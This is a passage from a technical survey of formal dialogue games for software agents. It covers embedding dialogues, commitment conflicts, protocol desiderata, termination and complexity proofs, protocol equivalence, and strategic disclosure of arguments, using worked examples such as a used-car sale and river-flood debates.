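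- Embedding, *G*[*H*|Φ]: they conduct *G* until they have made the sequence of moves Φ, then switch to *H*. When *H* is complete, *G* resumes where it stopped.
- Testing, ⟨*p*⟩: they check whether *p* is true. If it is false, the innermost open dialogue ends at once, and otherwise it continues.

A combination is itself a dialogue, so the agents can combine it further, for example by embedding a sequence of three dialogues in a fourth. The definition of testing does not specify how the agents find out whether *p* is true.

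### Buying a used car

McBurney and Parsons illustrate embedding with a buyer and a seller of used cars.

| Step | Speaker | Move | Open dialogues afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Buyer | Proposes an information-seeking dialogue about cars | Control |
| 2 | Seller | Agrees | Control, cars |
| 3 | Buyer | Asks which cars and models the seller has | Control, cars |
| 4 | Seller | Proposes a return to the control layer | Control, cars |
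| 5 | Buyer | Agrees | Control, cars |
| 6 | Seller | Proposes an information-seeking dialogue about the budget | Control, cars |
| 7 | Buyer | Agrees | Control, cars, budget |
| 8 | Seller | Asks for the budget | Control, cars, budget |
| 9 | Buyer | Answers $8,000 | Control, cars |
| 10 | Seller | Lists two Mazdas and a Toyota | Control |

Let *G* be the dialogue about cars and *H* the one about the budget, and let Φ be the buyer's question at step 3 followed by the seller's proposal at step 4. The conversation is then *G*[*H*|Φ]. *G* stays open while the agents discuss the budget, and when *H* closes at step 9, the buyer's question is still waiting for an answer. (The seller has meanwhile learned how much the buyer can spend before naming a single car.)

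Next, the seller proposes three persuasion dialogues in sequence about which criteria matter most in choosing a car. The buyer accepts that the make comes first. They don't agree on the second criterion because the buyer can't judge an engine without taking it apart and would rather go by mileage. In the third dialogue, the seller argues for the number of previous owners and the buyer for mileage and age.

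The buyer then proposes a negotiation inside this third dialogue and offers to accept the number of owners instead of age if the seller accepts mileage instead of engine condition. The seller agrees, the negotiation closes, and the persuasion dialogue resumes and closes immediately.

Neither has persuaded the other of anything in this last exchange. McBurney and Parsons acknowledge that not everyone considers a negotiation inside a persuasion dialogue valid, but they would let the participants decide. They therefore require only the participants' consent, which the finance minister's deal could also have.

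### When commitments clash

An embedded dialogue can leave a participant with commitments that contradict those from the outer dialogue. Suppose the seller claims during a persuasion dialogue that a car has had one owner, then admits in an embedded information-seeking dialogue that it has had three. In McBurney and Parsons's framework, each game has its own commitment rules, which apply only to moves in that game. When the persuasion dialogue resumes, the seller is still committed to one owner in that dialogue and to three in the embedded one, and no rule determines which commitment prevails.

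A designer could extend either of the earlier rules for contradictions within a single dialogue to conflicts between inner and outer commitments. The inner commitment prevails if a later statement replaces an earlier one, and the outer commitment prevails if the earlier statement stands until the speaker withdraws it. The first rule seems better when the inner dialogue is about facts, since the agents presumably opened it to find something out. It works less well for a negotiation, where the buyer who agrees to use the number of owners is making a concession, not claiming that it matters more than age.

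In *Knowing when to bargain*, Wells and Reed define a persuasion game and a negotiation game, with a rule for moving from the first to the second. They keep a single set of commitment stores throughout the conversation. In their example, one agent asks another to perform a task and gives two reasons, but the other refuses. The first agent then offers something in return, and the second makes a counter-offer and finally accepts a revised offer.

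A shared store doesn't by itself prevent contradictory commitments. Under the rules, rejecting the task adds "not the task" to the second agent's store, and accepting the offer adds "the task" without removing its negation, so the agent ends up committed to both. The example's table omits the effect of the rejection. In Wells and Reed's 2012 version of the game, a rejection only removes a commitment, so this contradiction does not arise.

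The later version also changes when the agents may bargain. In the first version, the agent making a request could make an offer as soon as the other agent rejected the request. In the later version, it must first give at least one argument, though a token argument is enough. Once it may bargain, the moves of both games are legal, so the agents can shift to bargaining gradually.

### Establishing the facts before choosing an action

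Riley and colleagues built a working system in which inquiries about facts take place inside a persuasion dialogue about what to do. One agent opens the main dialogue with a goal. Each agent then opens an inquiry to check whether the statements it uses to describe the present situation are true, leaving out any the group has already discussed. The agents argue about actions only after these inquiries, using the argument scheme and critical questions of Atkinson and colleagues.

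When no agent has anything more to say, the program works out which arguments attack which. As in Black and Atkinson's deliberation system, a ranking of values determines which attacks succeed, but here the whole group shares one ranking. The program then recommends an action that an accepted argument supports. Users can change the ranking afterwards and see whether the recommendation changes.

The example is a debate about British tuition fees between agents for a student union, a university staff union and the government. The goal is to keep education on budget, and the agents rank national economic security above job security and job security above equality. Through the inquiries, the agents establish, among other things, that education is over budget, because spending is 13.1 while expected returns and acceptable losses total 10.

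The student union's agent proposes a graduate tax, and the staff union's agent replies that such a tax is impossible. The government's agent argues that raising fees would promote national economic security, but also that it would harm equality. Since equality ranks lowest, that objection fails, and the system recommends raising fees.

The recommendation is odd, because the staff union's agent also asserts that no action can bring education back on budget. The system gives such objections the value "truth", which outranks every other value, and no agent has a reply, so the objection defeats the argument that higher fees would balance the budget. A separate argument, that higher fees would promote economic security, survives, but it doesn't mention the goal. The system therefore recommends an action for a goal that is unreachable according to the arguments it accepts.

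Riley and colleagues recognise the related danger that an agent with faulty knowledge could defeat every proposal with a well-chosen critical question, leaving the group with no recommendation.

In this system, agents must accept the result of an inquiry even if they believe otherwise or could construct an argument against it. If the inquiry produces arguments both for *p* and for not-*p*, the program accepts *p*, a rule that Riley and colleagues adopted for lack of time. They suggest that a designer should choose a rule to suit the application, such as a majority vote. Their rule makes the result depend on how the designer words *p*. Given contradictory evidence about the river, the program would predict a flood if *p* were "the river will flood", and no flood if *p* were "the river will stay within its banks".

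### A common language for games

Researchers have described dialogue games in prose, logic and diagrams, which makes the games hard to compare or to run with the same software. Wells and Reed's Dialogue Game Description Language provides a common format. A description first lists the players, the turn order and the stores, and then the moves, with each move's effects and the conditions under which it is legal. A program can check whether the description follows the language's grammar. Wells and Reed also want common software that can run any game written in the language, but they left most of that work for later.

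They rewrote a range of existing games in the language, and the results can be compared feature by feature. The table includes two games not described earlier. Walton designed CB for studying strategy, and the Toulmin Dialogue Game is Trevor Bench-Capon's game for building arguments with the structure that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin proposed.

| Game | Players | Turns | Stores | Ending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
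| Hamblin's H | 2 | One move each | One public store each | None |
| Mackenzie's DC | 2 | One move each | One public store each | None |
| Walton's CB | 2 | One move each, up to a set maximum | One public store each | A player gives up its thesis, or turns run out and the player with more commitments wins |
| Walton and Krabbe's PPD | 2 | Several moves each | Public assertions and concessions, private dark-side commitments | A player gives up its thesis |
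| Toulmin Dialogue Game | 2 and a referee | Depends on the last move | One public store each and a shared stack of claims | The stack is empty |

Rewriting the games also exposed gaps in the originals. Hamblin lets a player declare no commitment and ask "why" in the same turn, but does not make clear that both must concern the same statement. PPD has no rules for filling the stores of dark-side commitments, and Wells and Reed had to supply the rule for when the game ends.

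A description can follow the grammar and still be wrong. In the published version of DC, a player can claim a statement only if the hearer is already committed to it and the speaker isn't. Both players' commitment stores are empty at the start, so nobody could open the game with a claim. Mackenzie's rule only forbids claims to which both players are already committed, so this is probably a mistake, but a program that followed the description would reproduce it.

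### Are six types enough?

In *What Kind of Argument Are We Going to Have Today?*, Cogan, Parsons and McBurney (2005) examine whether an agent could use Walton and Krabbe's classification to choose what kind of dialogue to start. They consider only dialogues about beliefs.

On the usual reading, the choice between persuasion, information-seeking and inquiry depends on what each agent believes about *p* at the start. But an agent normally doesn't know what the other believes, so Cogan and colleagues restate the conditions for each type of dialogue in terms of what the first agent, A, believes about the other agent, B, and what A wants.

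They also relax some conditions. A can try to persuade B even if B has no interest in settling the matter, as doorstep preachers do. A can ask for information without knowing whether B has it, as a lost traveller does when asking strangers for directions.

This still leaves gaps. If A already has a view about *p*, the only dialogue about *p* that it can start is persuasion, although it might want to check its view or hear B's reasons. Cogan and colleagues add four types:

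| Type | What A wants | What A must believe about B | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verify | To confirm that B believes *p* | Nothing in particular | A teacher checks that a student knows an answer |
| Query | To hear B's argument for *p* | Not that B has no view | Someone finds out an opponent's reasons before a debate |
| Query2 | To work out with B whether *p* is true | That B has no view | A researcher who thinks an idea is new works through it with a colleague |
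| Query3 | To find an argument for *p* with B's help | Nothing in particular | A lawyer and a defendant prepare a defence |

A query succeeds only if A finds B's argument acceptable. But Cogan and colleagues note that if A seeks B's argument to prepare for a persuasion dialogue about *p* itself, a failed query may help A more than a successful one, presumably because A then knows B's reasons and has an answer to them.

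The protocols for Query2 and Query3 have the same steps as the inquiry protocol, and only the starting conditions differ. Much of the expansion therefore applies existing rules in new situations. A designer who already has an inquiry protocol mainly needs to let agents use it when they have an opinion.

Cogan and colleagues don't consider their list complete either. In *Agent-based Dialogues to Support Plan Execution by Human Teams*, Tang, Norman and Parsons identify another type of dialogue from studies of human teams, in which members volunteer information they think matters to the task. Information-seeking doesn't cover this well because it starts with a question.

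### Do combinations keep the guarantees of their parts?

When the agents fix a combination in advance, it is easy to tell whether it ends. If *G* and *H* always end, whatever the agents have learned beforehand, then *G*; *H*, *G*ⁿ and *G*[*H*|Φ] also always end, because each contains a fixed number of dialogues.

In McBurney and Parsons's framework, participants can return to the control layer at any time and open another embedded dialogue. Two agents could do this forever, even if each dialogue was certain to end. McBurney and Parsons assume that the participants are reasonable, and leave the conditions that would guarantee termination to further research. Riley and colleagues avoid the problem by having each agent open its inquiry before the argument about actions begins.

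Soundness is easier to lose. Suppose a persuasion game is sound, meaning that Lower concedes a claim only if the arguments presented support it. Upper claims that the river will flood but cannot show it, so the agents open an embedded negotiation, and Upper offers to lend Lower a pump if Lower concedes the claim. Lower accepts. The negotiation has worked properly, since both agents prefer the deal to no deal. But if the concession carries over to the persuasion dialogue, Upper wins that dialogue with a claim that no argument supports.

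Embedding an inquiry is safer, but the outer dialogue can still misuse its result. Even if the inquiry in Riley and colleagues' system finds every relevant argument, the program will still accept *p* over not-*p* when the argument for not-*p* is much stronger.

None of these general frameworks includes a theorem about when dialogues remain sound after they are combined or nested, and Cogan and colleagues left the rules for building larger protocols from smaller ones to future work. Black and Hunter proved soundness and completeness for argument inquiries nested inside warrant inquiries, but they designed the two games together, with the same logic, commitment stores and strategy.

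## Termination, predictable outcomes and other tests of a protocol

By the early 2000s, designers had several protocols for the same type of dialogue but little guidance on choosing among them. McBurney and Parsons proposed the first list of criteria for judging them. The table sorts their thirteen criteria by what each one protects.

| What it protects | Desideratum | What the protocol should do |
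| --- | --- | --- |
| The point of talking | Dialogue purpose | State what it is for, and have rules that help to achieve it |
| | Soundness of argumentation | Start from a specific theory of argument, which participants may agree to change |
| The participants | Individual purposes | Let agents pursue their own aims within the overall purpose |
| | Formal inclusiveness | Admit any agent that is qualified and willing |
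| | Transparency | Tell agents the rules beforehand, including any consequences outside the dialogue |
| | Fairness | Treat agents equally, or make unequal treatment explicit |
| | Self-transformation | Let agents change their minds and retract commitments, perhaps under conditions |
| Progress | Encouragement of resolution | Help dialogues to reach a normal end |
| | Rule-consistency | Avoid deadlocks and endless cycles |
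| | Discouragement of disruption | Discourage behaviour such as constant repetition |
| Checking and cost | Externalization | Refer only to verifiable linguistic behaviour |
| | System simplicity | Give each locution a specific job, and have no needless rules |
| | Computational simplicity | Demand as little computation as possible |

McBurney and Parsons deliberately left out two other criteria. A protocol need not resemble human conversation, since a program might negotiate with thousands of others at once. Nor should it require participants to reason in a particular way, because nobody could verify whether they did.

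For negotiations, they consider adding a requirement that the outcome be Pareto optimal, meaning that no other outcome would benefit one agent without harming another. They think this follows automatically when agents take part freely, but two agents can freely accept a deal without discovering another that both would prefer, as Ann and Ben did when they agreed on the harbour restaurant.

McBurney, Parsons and Wooldridge then assessed several dialogue-game protocols and FIPA ACL against the list. McBurney and Parsons report that all of them fell short to some extent. FIPA ACL has no rules for combining locutions and no support for argument, and its sincerity condition violates externalization. The protocol that Amgoud, Maudet and Parsons based on DC also has conditions on private mental states, and McBurney and Parsons point out that it has no locution for retraction, so agents cannot openly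 change their minds.

No protocol could satisfy every item fully, because some of them conflict. If agents can retract freely, Upper can claim that the river will flood, retract the claim when Lower finds a good objection, and then claim it again. Banning retraction would stop this but also prevent Upper from admitting a mistake. McBurney and Parsons, following Krabbe, think the right balance depends on the application. PPD compromises by allowing retraction but penalizing it.

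Protecting participants can also make a dialogue harder to finish. In an example from Shaheen and colleagues, two experts ignore a third expert's suggestion and propose to close the discussion. The third refuses until they respond. The power to refuse keeps the majority from silencing a colleague, but an uncooperative participant could also use it to keep the discussion open.

### Attitudes to asserting and accepting

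Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud (2002), in *An analysis of formal inter-agent dialogues*, kept their protocols as simple as possible so that they could prove properties of them. Their agents can assert, accept, question and challenge, and an assertion can be a single statement or a set of premises. Each agent reasons from its own beliefs and the other's commitment store.

Arguments have much the same form and strength as in Black and Hunter's inquiries, but here the premises must logically imply the conclusion. One argument attacks another by contradicting one of its premises, and the attack fails if the target is stronger. An argument is *acceptable* if it belongs to the resulting grounded extension.

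Agents differ in the test that a statement *p* must pass before they assert it or accept it:

| Test | Attitude when asserting | Attitude when accepting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent has an argument for *p* | Confident | Credulous |
| It also has no stronger argument for not-*p* | Careful | Cautious |
| It has an acceptable argument for *p* | Thoughtful | Skeptical |

The careful attitude is an addition from Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud (2003), in *Properties and complexity of some formal inter-agent dialogues*.

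The third test can allow a prediction that the second rules out, so it is not simply a stricter version. Suppose Upper has a weak belief that the river will flood, a stronger argument that it won't because the reservoir has room, and a still stronger belief that the reservoir has no room. A careful Upper cannot predict a flood because it has a stronger argument against one, but a thoughtful Upper can, because its belief about the reservoir defeats that argument and reinstates the prediction.

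A confident but skeptical agent may assert things that it would not accept from another agent. Parsons and colleagues think this can make sense when computation is limited, since the agent can say what seems reasonable and examine it properly only if another agent objects.

### The three protocols

In the information-seeking protocol, agent A asks B whether *p* is true:

1. B asserts *p* or not-*p*, or says that it cannot answer, which ends the dialogue.
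2. A accepts the answer if its attitude allows. Otherwise A challenges it.
3. B replies to a challenge with its premises.
4. A accepts or challenges each premise in turn, and then accepts the answer if it now can.

In the inquiry protocol, one agent offers a rule such as "if *q* then *p*". The other accepts it and then supplies *q* or a further rule, "if *r* then *q*", and they continue until the chain reaches facts or one of them has nothing to add. The agents can easily miss a proof. Suppose the first knows "if *q* then *p*" and "if *r* then *p*", and the second knows only *r*. They fail to prove *p* if the first agent starts with "if *q* then *p*". A 2003 version lets an agent assert all its relevant rules at once, or pass. The agents can still miss a proof, because it may not be the turn of the agent with the crucial step when that step is relevant.

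In the persuasion protocol, A asserts *p*. B must accept *p* if its attitude allows, and otherwise must assert not-*p* if it can. B may challenge *p* only if it can do neither. When B asserts not-*p*, the agents swap roles.

All three protocols have a rule against repetition. In the 2002 version, an agent may not repeat a locution with the same content, and the dialogue ends if the agent has no other move. In the 2003 version, a repetition ends the dialogue.

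### Why the dialogues end

The general proof of termination assumes that both agents have finite belief bases and fill their locutions only with material from those bases, so the number of possible moves is finite. A dialogue cannot continue after a repeated move, so it must eventually end. It can still be very long, because an agent with *n* beliefs has 2ⁿ sets of premises that it could conceivably assert.

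Parsons and colleagues get a much better limit by following each protocol step by step. In this information-seeking dialogue, Upper is skeptical and has strong evidence that the gauge does not read four metres.

| Move | Speaker | Locution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Upper | question *flood* |
| 2 | Lower | assert *flood* |
| 3 | Upper | challenge *flood* |
| 4 | Lower | assert *gauge* and "if *gauge* then *flood*" |
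| 5 | Upper | challenge *gauge* |
| 6 | Lower | assert *gauge* |
| 7 | Upper | challenge *gauge* again, which ends the dialogue |

Lower can always answer a challenge, because agents assert only statements for which they have an argument. But *gauge* is one of Lower's basic beliefs, so Lower's only support for it is *gauge* itself. Upper learns nothing new at move 6 and has no reply except the challenge it has already made. The same happens with any premise that Upper can't accept. Upper therefore goes through Lower's premises at most once. Since Lower can't have more premises than beliefs, the dialogue's length is at most proportional to the size of Lower's belief base, whatever the agents' attitudes.

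For an inquiry, the limit is proportional to the number of pooled beliefs, and for persuasion to the size of the larger belief base.

Without the rule against repetition, moves 5 and 6 could alternate forever. Even with the rule, a dialogue may never end if agents can ask about anything they like. The earlier protocol of Amgoud, Maudet and Parsons lets an agent ask about any statement at almost any point, and a logical language contains infinitely many statements. An agent could ask about *p*, then "*p* and *q*", then "*p* and *q* and *r*", and never repeat itself. An agent could also keep asking "why" forever if the other agent kept inventing premises, and Prakken's relevance rule does not prevent this either.

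A drawback of this guarantee is that Upper, in the example, never has to reveal its evidence about the gauge, so Lower cannot correct it if it is wrong. Parsons and colleagues acknowledge that ending a persuasion dialogue in this way is "rather unnatural". They would prefer to let agents argue about the grounds for a counterclaim and return to earlier statements, but left that for future work.

### Short dialogues with hard moves

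A dialogue can have few moves and still take far too long, because an agent may need a great deal of computation to decide on a single move. For beliefs in ordinary propositional logic, Parsons and colleagues prove these results:

| Question for the agent | Complexity |
| --- | --- |
| Does the conclusion follow from its beliefs, even if they are inconsistent? | co-NP-complete |
| Is there an argument for the conclusion? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
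| Does a given argument contain no unnecessary premises? | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does any argument attack a given argument? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

Σ₂ᵖ is on the same level of the polynomial hierarchy as Π₂ᵖ. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems would be as hard for a computer that could solve any NP-complete problem in one step as NP-complete problems are for an ordinary computer.

The second question is harder than the first because inconsistent beliefs imply every conclusion. To find a usable argument, the agent has to choose a subset of its beliefs and show that they can all be true together. It then has to check that the conclusion holds in every case where they are all true.

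Confident and credulous agents only have to find an argument. Thoughtful and skeptical agents also have to look for attackers, for arguments against those attackers, and so on. This is consistent with the earlier result that a program can compute the grounded extension in polynomial time, because that result assumes that the arguments and attacks are already listed, while here much of the difficulty lies in constructing them.

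Parsons and colleagues suggest using a simpler logic. With Horn clauses, which are essentially facts and rules of the form "if *a* and *b* then *c*", a program can find proofs in polynomial time. But such a language can express less, so there is a trade-off between soundness of argumentation and computational simplicity.

### When the starting beliefs fix the result

A protocol has outcome determinism if the agents' starting beliefs and the rules fix the result, whatever legal moves the agents choose. *On the Outcomes of Formal Inter-agent Dialogues* (Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud, 2003) investigates whether its protocols have this property, mainly for thoughtful and skeptical agents.

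They show that the order of moves can matter. One of their abstract examples works like this. Upper believes that the hills had heavy rain, and has two lines of argument from the rain to a flood:

- Heavy rain fills the reservoir, and a full reservoir leads to a flood.
- Heavy rain makes the crew open the dam, and an open dam leads to a flood.

Lower believes that the reservoir is full, and that the reservoir cannot be full while the dam is open. All the beliefs are equally strong. If Upper uses the first argument, Lower accepts that the river will flood. If Upper starts with the second, Lower can object that the dam must be closed because the reservoir is full. Upper can't recover by switching to the first argument, because its claim that the dam is open now gives Lower an argument that the reservoir is not full.

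The pooled beliefs contain both lines of argument and the conflict between them, so by the grounded standard they do not support the claim of a flood. Upper succeeds only if it does not mention the dam.

Parsons and colleagues describe two views of how much an agent's choice of arguments should affect the outcome. One is that an agent should be able to get a better result by choosing well. The other is that a protocol should work like a well-designed auction, where the result depends on how much the bidders value the item and not on the order of their bids. They think the choice between these views depends on the setting. A hospital would presumably want two agents with the same records to reach the same recommendation every time, but a seller's agent might refuse to join a negotiation that gave it no control over what it disclosed.

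Parsons and colleagues would make the result predictable by having agents answer each challenge with every argument they have, assert every rule that might supply the next step, and speak without taking turns. This avoids exchanging entire belief bases, but the researchers had not found a systematic way to identify the smallest set of statements needed. Black and Hunter's theorems instead rely on a strategy that selects each move.

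A predictable result can still be a bad one. Suppose Upper believes *q* and "if *q* then *p*", while Lower believes only not-*p*, and both agents rank Upper's beliefs as more reliable. The pooled beliefs favour *p*, because the argument for it is stronger than Lower's belief. But under the persuasion protocol the dialogue goes as follows:

| Move | Speaker | Locution | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
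| 1 | Upper | assert *p* | It has an acceptable argument for *p* |
| 2 | Lower | assert not-*p* | It has heard no argument for *p*, and must contradict *p* if it can |
| 3 | Upper | assert *p* again, which ends the dialogue | It can't accept not-*p*, and must contradict it if it can |

The agents have not agreed, and Upper has never mentioned *q*. Treating the repetition as illegal and letting Upper challenge not-*p* instead would not help, since Lower would offer not-*p* as its own support. If Lower had challenged *p* at move 2, Upper would have given its premises and Lower would have accepted them, but the rules did not allow that challenge.

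This case also casts doubt on a theorem in the paper on outcomes, according to which the order of assertions makes no difference if and only if the agents end up accepting exactly what the pooled beliefs support. The "if" part is right, because pooled beliefs do not depend on what anyone says, but the "only if" part seems wrong as stated. In the dialogue above, the rules dictate every move, so the result is fixed, yet it differs from what the pooled beliefs support. The proof assumes that the agents could have brought out the missing argument by proceeding differently, but a protocol may not allow them to.

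### Rules that nobody can check

The attitudes raise the problem that externalization is supposed to prevent. If Lower says it cannot accept *p*, Upper can't tell whether Lower has an argument against *p* or is just being stubborn.

One reply is that the attitudes are part of an agent's strategy, not of the protocol. Parsons and colleagues similarly conclude that a decision-making mechanism inside the agent chooses the message. On this reading, the public rules at move 2 allow Lower to accept, contradict or challenge, and its attitude determines which it does.

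The reply only partly works, because the steps of their protocols refer directly to the attitudes. A designer could remove those references, and a referee could still enforce the rule against repetition. But the results about what agents accept would then hold only for agents that follow the attitudes voluntarily. The termination proof would also need a public substitute for the finite belief bases, such as a fixed list of permitted statements, because a dishonest agent could otherwise keep inventing premises.

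### When two protocols are the same

A new protocol may just be an old one with different names for its locutions. McBurney, Parsons and Johnson, in *When are two protocols the same?*, mention a protocol published in both English and French, whose two versions differ only in this way. They define five kinds of equivalence, listed here from strictest to loosest:

| Equivalence | Condition |
| --- | --- |
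| Syntactic | The locutions and rules are identical |
| Bisimulation | From matching commitments, any change that one move can make under either protocol is also possible in one move under the other |
| Equal-length final-state | Every dialogue that ends under either protocol has a counterpart under the other with the same final commitments and the same number of moves |
| Similar-length final-state | The same, except that the two lengths only have to fall in the same band, such as 1 to 10 moves |
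| Final-state | The final commitments match, whatever the lengths |

Each kind of equivalence implies those below it but not those above it. Because the bands are fixed, two protocols that are each equivalent to a third are also equivalent to each other. A looser definition, such as "within five moves of each other", would not ensure this.

To separate the second kind of equivalence from the third, McBurney and colleagues compare two small protocols. In the first, agents can only promise actions, and the dialogue ends after two promises. The second adds a locution for withdrawing a promise, but a dialogue ends normally only if it consists of two promises and no withdrawals. The dialogues that end normally are the same in both, so the protocols are equal-length final-state equivalent. They are not bisimulation equivalent, because no move in the first protocol can cancel a promise.

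McBurney and Parsons suggest that knowing two protocols are equivalent lets a designer infer properties of one from the other, such as termination. This depends on the kind of equivalence. In the same example, every dialogue under the first protocol ends after two moves, while agents using the second can promise and withdraw forever. Final-state equivalence doesn't cover dialogues that never end, so a designer can't use it to infer whether a protocol terminates.

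### Checking a protocol by computer

Proving properties by hand is slow, and a small change to the rules can invalidate a proof. *An Executable Specification of a Formal Argumentation Protocol* (Artikis, Sergot and Pitt, 2006) presents a protocol in a form that a program can run and analyse. It builds on Gerhard Brewka's formal version of the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's theory of disputation, in which a proponent defends a thesis, an opponent questions it, and a determiner decides whether the defence has succeeded. The opponent can, for example, reply to *p* with "not-*p* is the case for all you have shown", which demands a defence without claiming that *p* is false.

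Artikis and colleagues separate three things that the word "legal" can blur:

- what an agent is physically able to say
- what counts as a proper and timely move under the protocol, and what effect it has
- what an agent is permitted or obliged to do, and the sanctions if it does otherwise

An agent may be able to send a message that does not count as a move. It may also make a valid move that is forbidden, perhaps because the move leads to undesirable dialogues. The specification lets participants object to one another's actions and includes an optional rule that silence implies consent. It covers only behaviour an outside observer can see, in line with externalization.

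They wrote the rules in C+, a language for describing actions and their effects. A typical law has the form "this action causes this effect if this condition holds". Such a law could specify that claiming *p* puts *p* in the speaker's store if it is the speaker's turn. Other laws make facts persist until an action changes them. Together, the laws define all the possible states of the dialogue and the moves that lead from one to another.

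A program called the Causal Calculator can then answer three kinds of query. Given a starting state and a record of moves, it can compute the present state, including what each agent may do. It can search for a sequence of moves that leads to a chosen state. It can also work backwards to earlier states, which helps an agent that has crashed rejoin the dialogue. Artikis and colleagues also used such queries to prove properties of the protocol.

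In C+, each quantity can take only finitely many values, so a designer has to limit what the agents can talk about. But even a small model can reveal serious mistakes. For example, Wells and Reed's published description of DC doesn't let anyone open the game with a claim, and a search for a legal opening claim would have revealed this.

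## Strategic play, and whether the winner of a formal dialogue is right

A protocol can terminate and give predictable results and still let the wrong side win. "Wrong" is ambiguous here, because a winning claim can meet any of three standards:

- It follows from what the participants said.
- It follows from their pooled beliefs.
- It is true.

The soundness results for disputes and jointly built arguments concern the first standard, and Black and Hunter's theorems on inquiry concern the second. Self-interested agents can make a dialogue meet one standard but not the other just by choosing what to say.

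### Winning by saying less

Suppose a third agent, Depot, keeps the maintenance records for the river gauges.

| Argument | Who has it | What it attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *A*: The river will flood tonight, since the gauge reads four metres | Upper | Nothing |
| *B*: A notice lists the gauge as faulty, so its reading is no evidence | Lower | *A* |
| *C*: A crew replaced the gauge this morning, so the notice is out of date | Depot | *B* |
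| *D*: The crew spent all day at the reservoir, so it can't have replaced the gauge | Upper | *C* |

If everyone reveals all their arguments, *D* has no attacker and defeats *C*. *B* is then accepted and defeats *A*, so the grounded extension is {*B*, *D*}. If Upper withholds *D*, *C* defeats *B* and reinstates *A*. The grounded extension is then {*A*, *C*}, and Upper wins.

Upper's claim now follows from what the agents said but not from their pooled beliefs. The claim may still be true, but if the river does flood, Upper will have been right by luck.

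The abstract version of this example comes from Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé, in *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics*. They point out that full disclosure would show that Upper contradicts itself, since one of its own arguments undermines its claim. Upper has not lied, though, and its commitment store is consistent. Black and Hunter's exhaustive strategy would have made it assert *D*.

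### How hard it is to choose what to say

Withholding is not always the better choice. *Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2013) studies disputes in which both players know the facts but each also has private rules for drawing conclusions from them. A player moves by making a set of its rules public. When rules support opposite conclusions and neither rule is stronger, no conclusion follows. Two of the paper's abstract examples could work as follows.

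In the first, both agents know that the gauge reads four metres, that the hills had heavy rain and that the relief channel is clear. Upper can argue for a flood from the gauge reading. It can also argue that the rain has filled the reservoir and that a full reservoir leads to a flood. Lower knows that the crew opens the relief channel when the reservoir is full, and that an open, clear channel prevents a flood. If Upper mentions only the gauge, Lower has no reply because it cannot show that the reservoir is full. If Upper adds the second argument, it gives Lower that missing premise and can no longer establish that there will be a flood.

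In the second, both know what the gauge reads, that the relief channel is empty for repairs, and that a crew is on duty. Lower can argue that the crew will open the sluice and that the empty channel will take the water. Upper knows that crews don't open a sluice onto a channel under repair. If Upper argues only from the gauge, Lower's reply succeeds. If Upper also plays its rule about repairs, the two rules about the sluice cancel out and Lower's reply fails.

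An agent that doesn't know the other side's rules can't tell which of these situations it is in. Governatori and colleagues prove that choosing a successful set of rules is NP-complete, even though a program can quickly work out what any given set implies.

In *Resistance to Corruption of Strategic Argumentation*, Maher (2016) obtains a similar result for Dung's frameworks under the grounded semantics and asks how much harder it is to cheat.

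| Situation | What the player has to find | Complexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest play | Arguments that put it ahead for now | NP-complete |
| Collusion | A sequence of legal moves by which both players bring about an agreed result | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Espionage | A strategy that wins whatever the opponent does, given the opponent's arguments | PSPACE-complete |

PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, including the whole polynomial hierarchy. Cheating is therefore harder than honest play if, as is usually assumed, the levels of the hierarchy differ. Maher counts this difficulty as protection against corruption. Earlier researchers had similarly argued that some voting systems are safe because manipulating them takes too much computation.

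The protection is limited because these results describe the worst case. Many disputes are small, and a spy can benefit from knowing the other side's arguments without computing a strategy that is certain to win.

### Guessing what the opponent knows

It is more realistic to assume that an agent can make an informed guess about its opponent than that it knows everything or nothing. In *Planning for Persuasion*, Black, Coles and Hampson give an agent a list of the arguments its opponent might have, with a probability for each possibility. They then look for the plan most likely to guarantee success, whatever the opponent does with its arguments.

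In a concrete version of their abstract example, Upper wants to establish that the river will flood. Lower may object that the reservoir has room, since it was half empty yesterday, or that the crew will open the sluice. Upper thinks there is a 40% chance that Lower has only the first objection, a 50% chance that it has only the second, and a 10% chance that it has both. Upper can answer the first with a sensor reading that shows the reservoir is full, and the second with news that a power cut has disabled the sluice. But if Lower hears about the power cut, it can infer that the sensor isn't working either.

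| Upper's plan | Probability of guaranteed success |
| --- | --- |
| Give the warning and the sensor reading | 0.4 |
| Give the warning, the sensor reading and the power cut together | 0.5 |
| Give the warning and the sensor reading, and mention the power cut only if losing | 0.9 |

The last plan fails only if Lower has both objections. If Lower knows only about the reservoir, it never hears of the power cut. If it knows only about the sluice, discrediting the sensor doesn't help Lower.

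Black and colleagues call such fixed sequences simple strategies. With six arguments there are about 6 × 10⁵⁷ possible strategies but only 1,081 simple ones, so an automated planner can search them. They tested the planner on eleven frameworks with up to 13 arguments. The average probability of guaranteed success ranged from 0.23 to 1, depending mainly on which arguments attacked which. In four of these frameworks they also let the opponent infer up to two new arguments from what it heard, which lowered the probability by 0.13 to 0.19.

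An agent can also learn about its opponents from experience. Hadjinikolis et al. (2013), in *Opponent Modelling in Persuasion Dialogues*, use an agent's past dialogues to estimate what else an opponent probably knows, given the knowledge it is already known to have. Calculating this exactly takes exponential time, so they approximate it by random sampling. Rienstra, Thimm and Oren (2013), in *Opponent Models with Uncertainty for Strategic Argumentation*, found in simulations that agents did better when their opponent models could represent more, including uncertainty.

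A better model of the opponent helps an agent win even when its claim is wrong. Black and colleagues state that their planner tries to persuade the opponent whether or not the goal is justified. If one agent has a good model of its opponent and the other has none, the first agent's victory is weaker evidence that their pooled beliefs support its claim.

### Making disclosure the best strategy

A designer could instead try to remove the incentive to withhold arguments. Mechanism design, a branch of economics, looks for rules under which self-interested agents bring about a result the designer wants. *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation* (Rahwan and Larson, 2008) applies it to Dung's frameworks. All the agents submit arguments at the same time, and a program computes the grounded extension of everything submitted. The mechanism is *strategy-proof* if no agent can do better than submitting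 all its arguments, whatever the others submit. If every agent does so, the result is what their combined arguments support.

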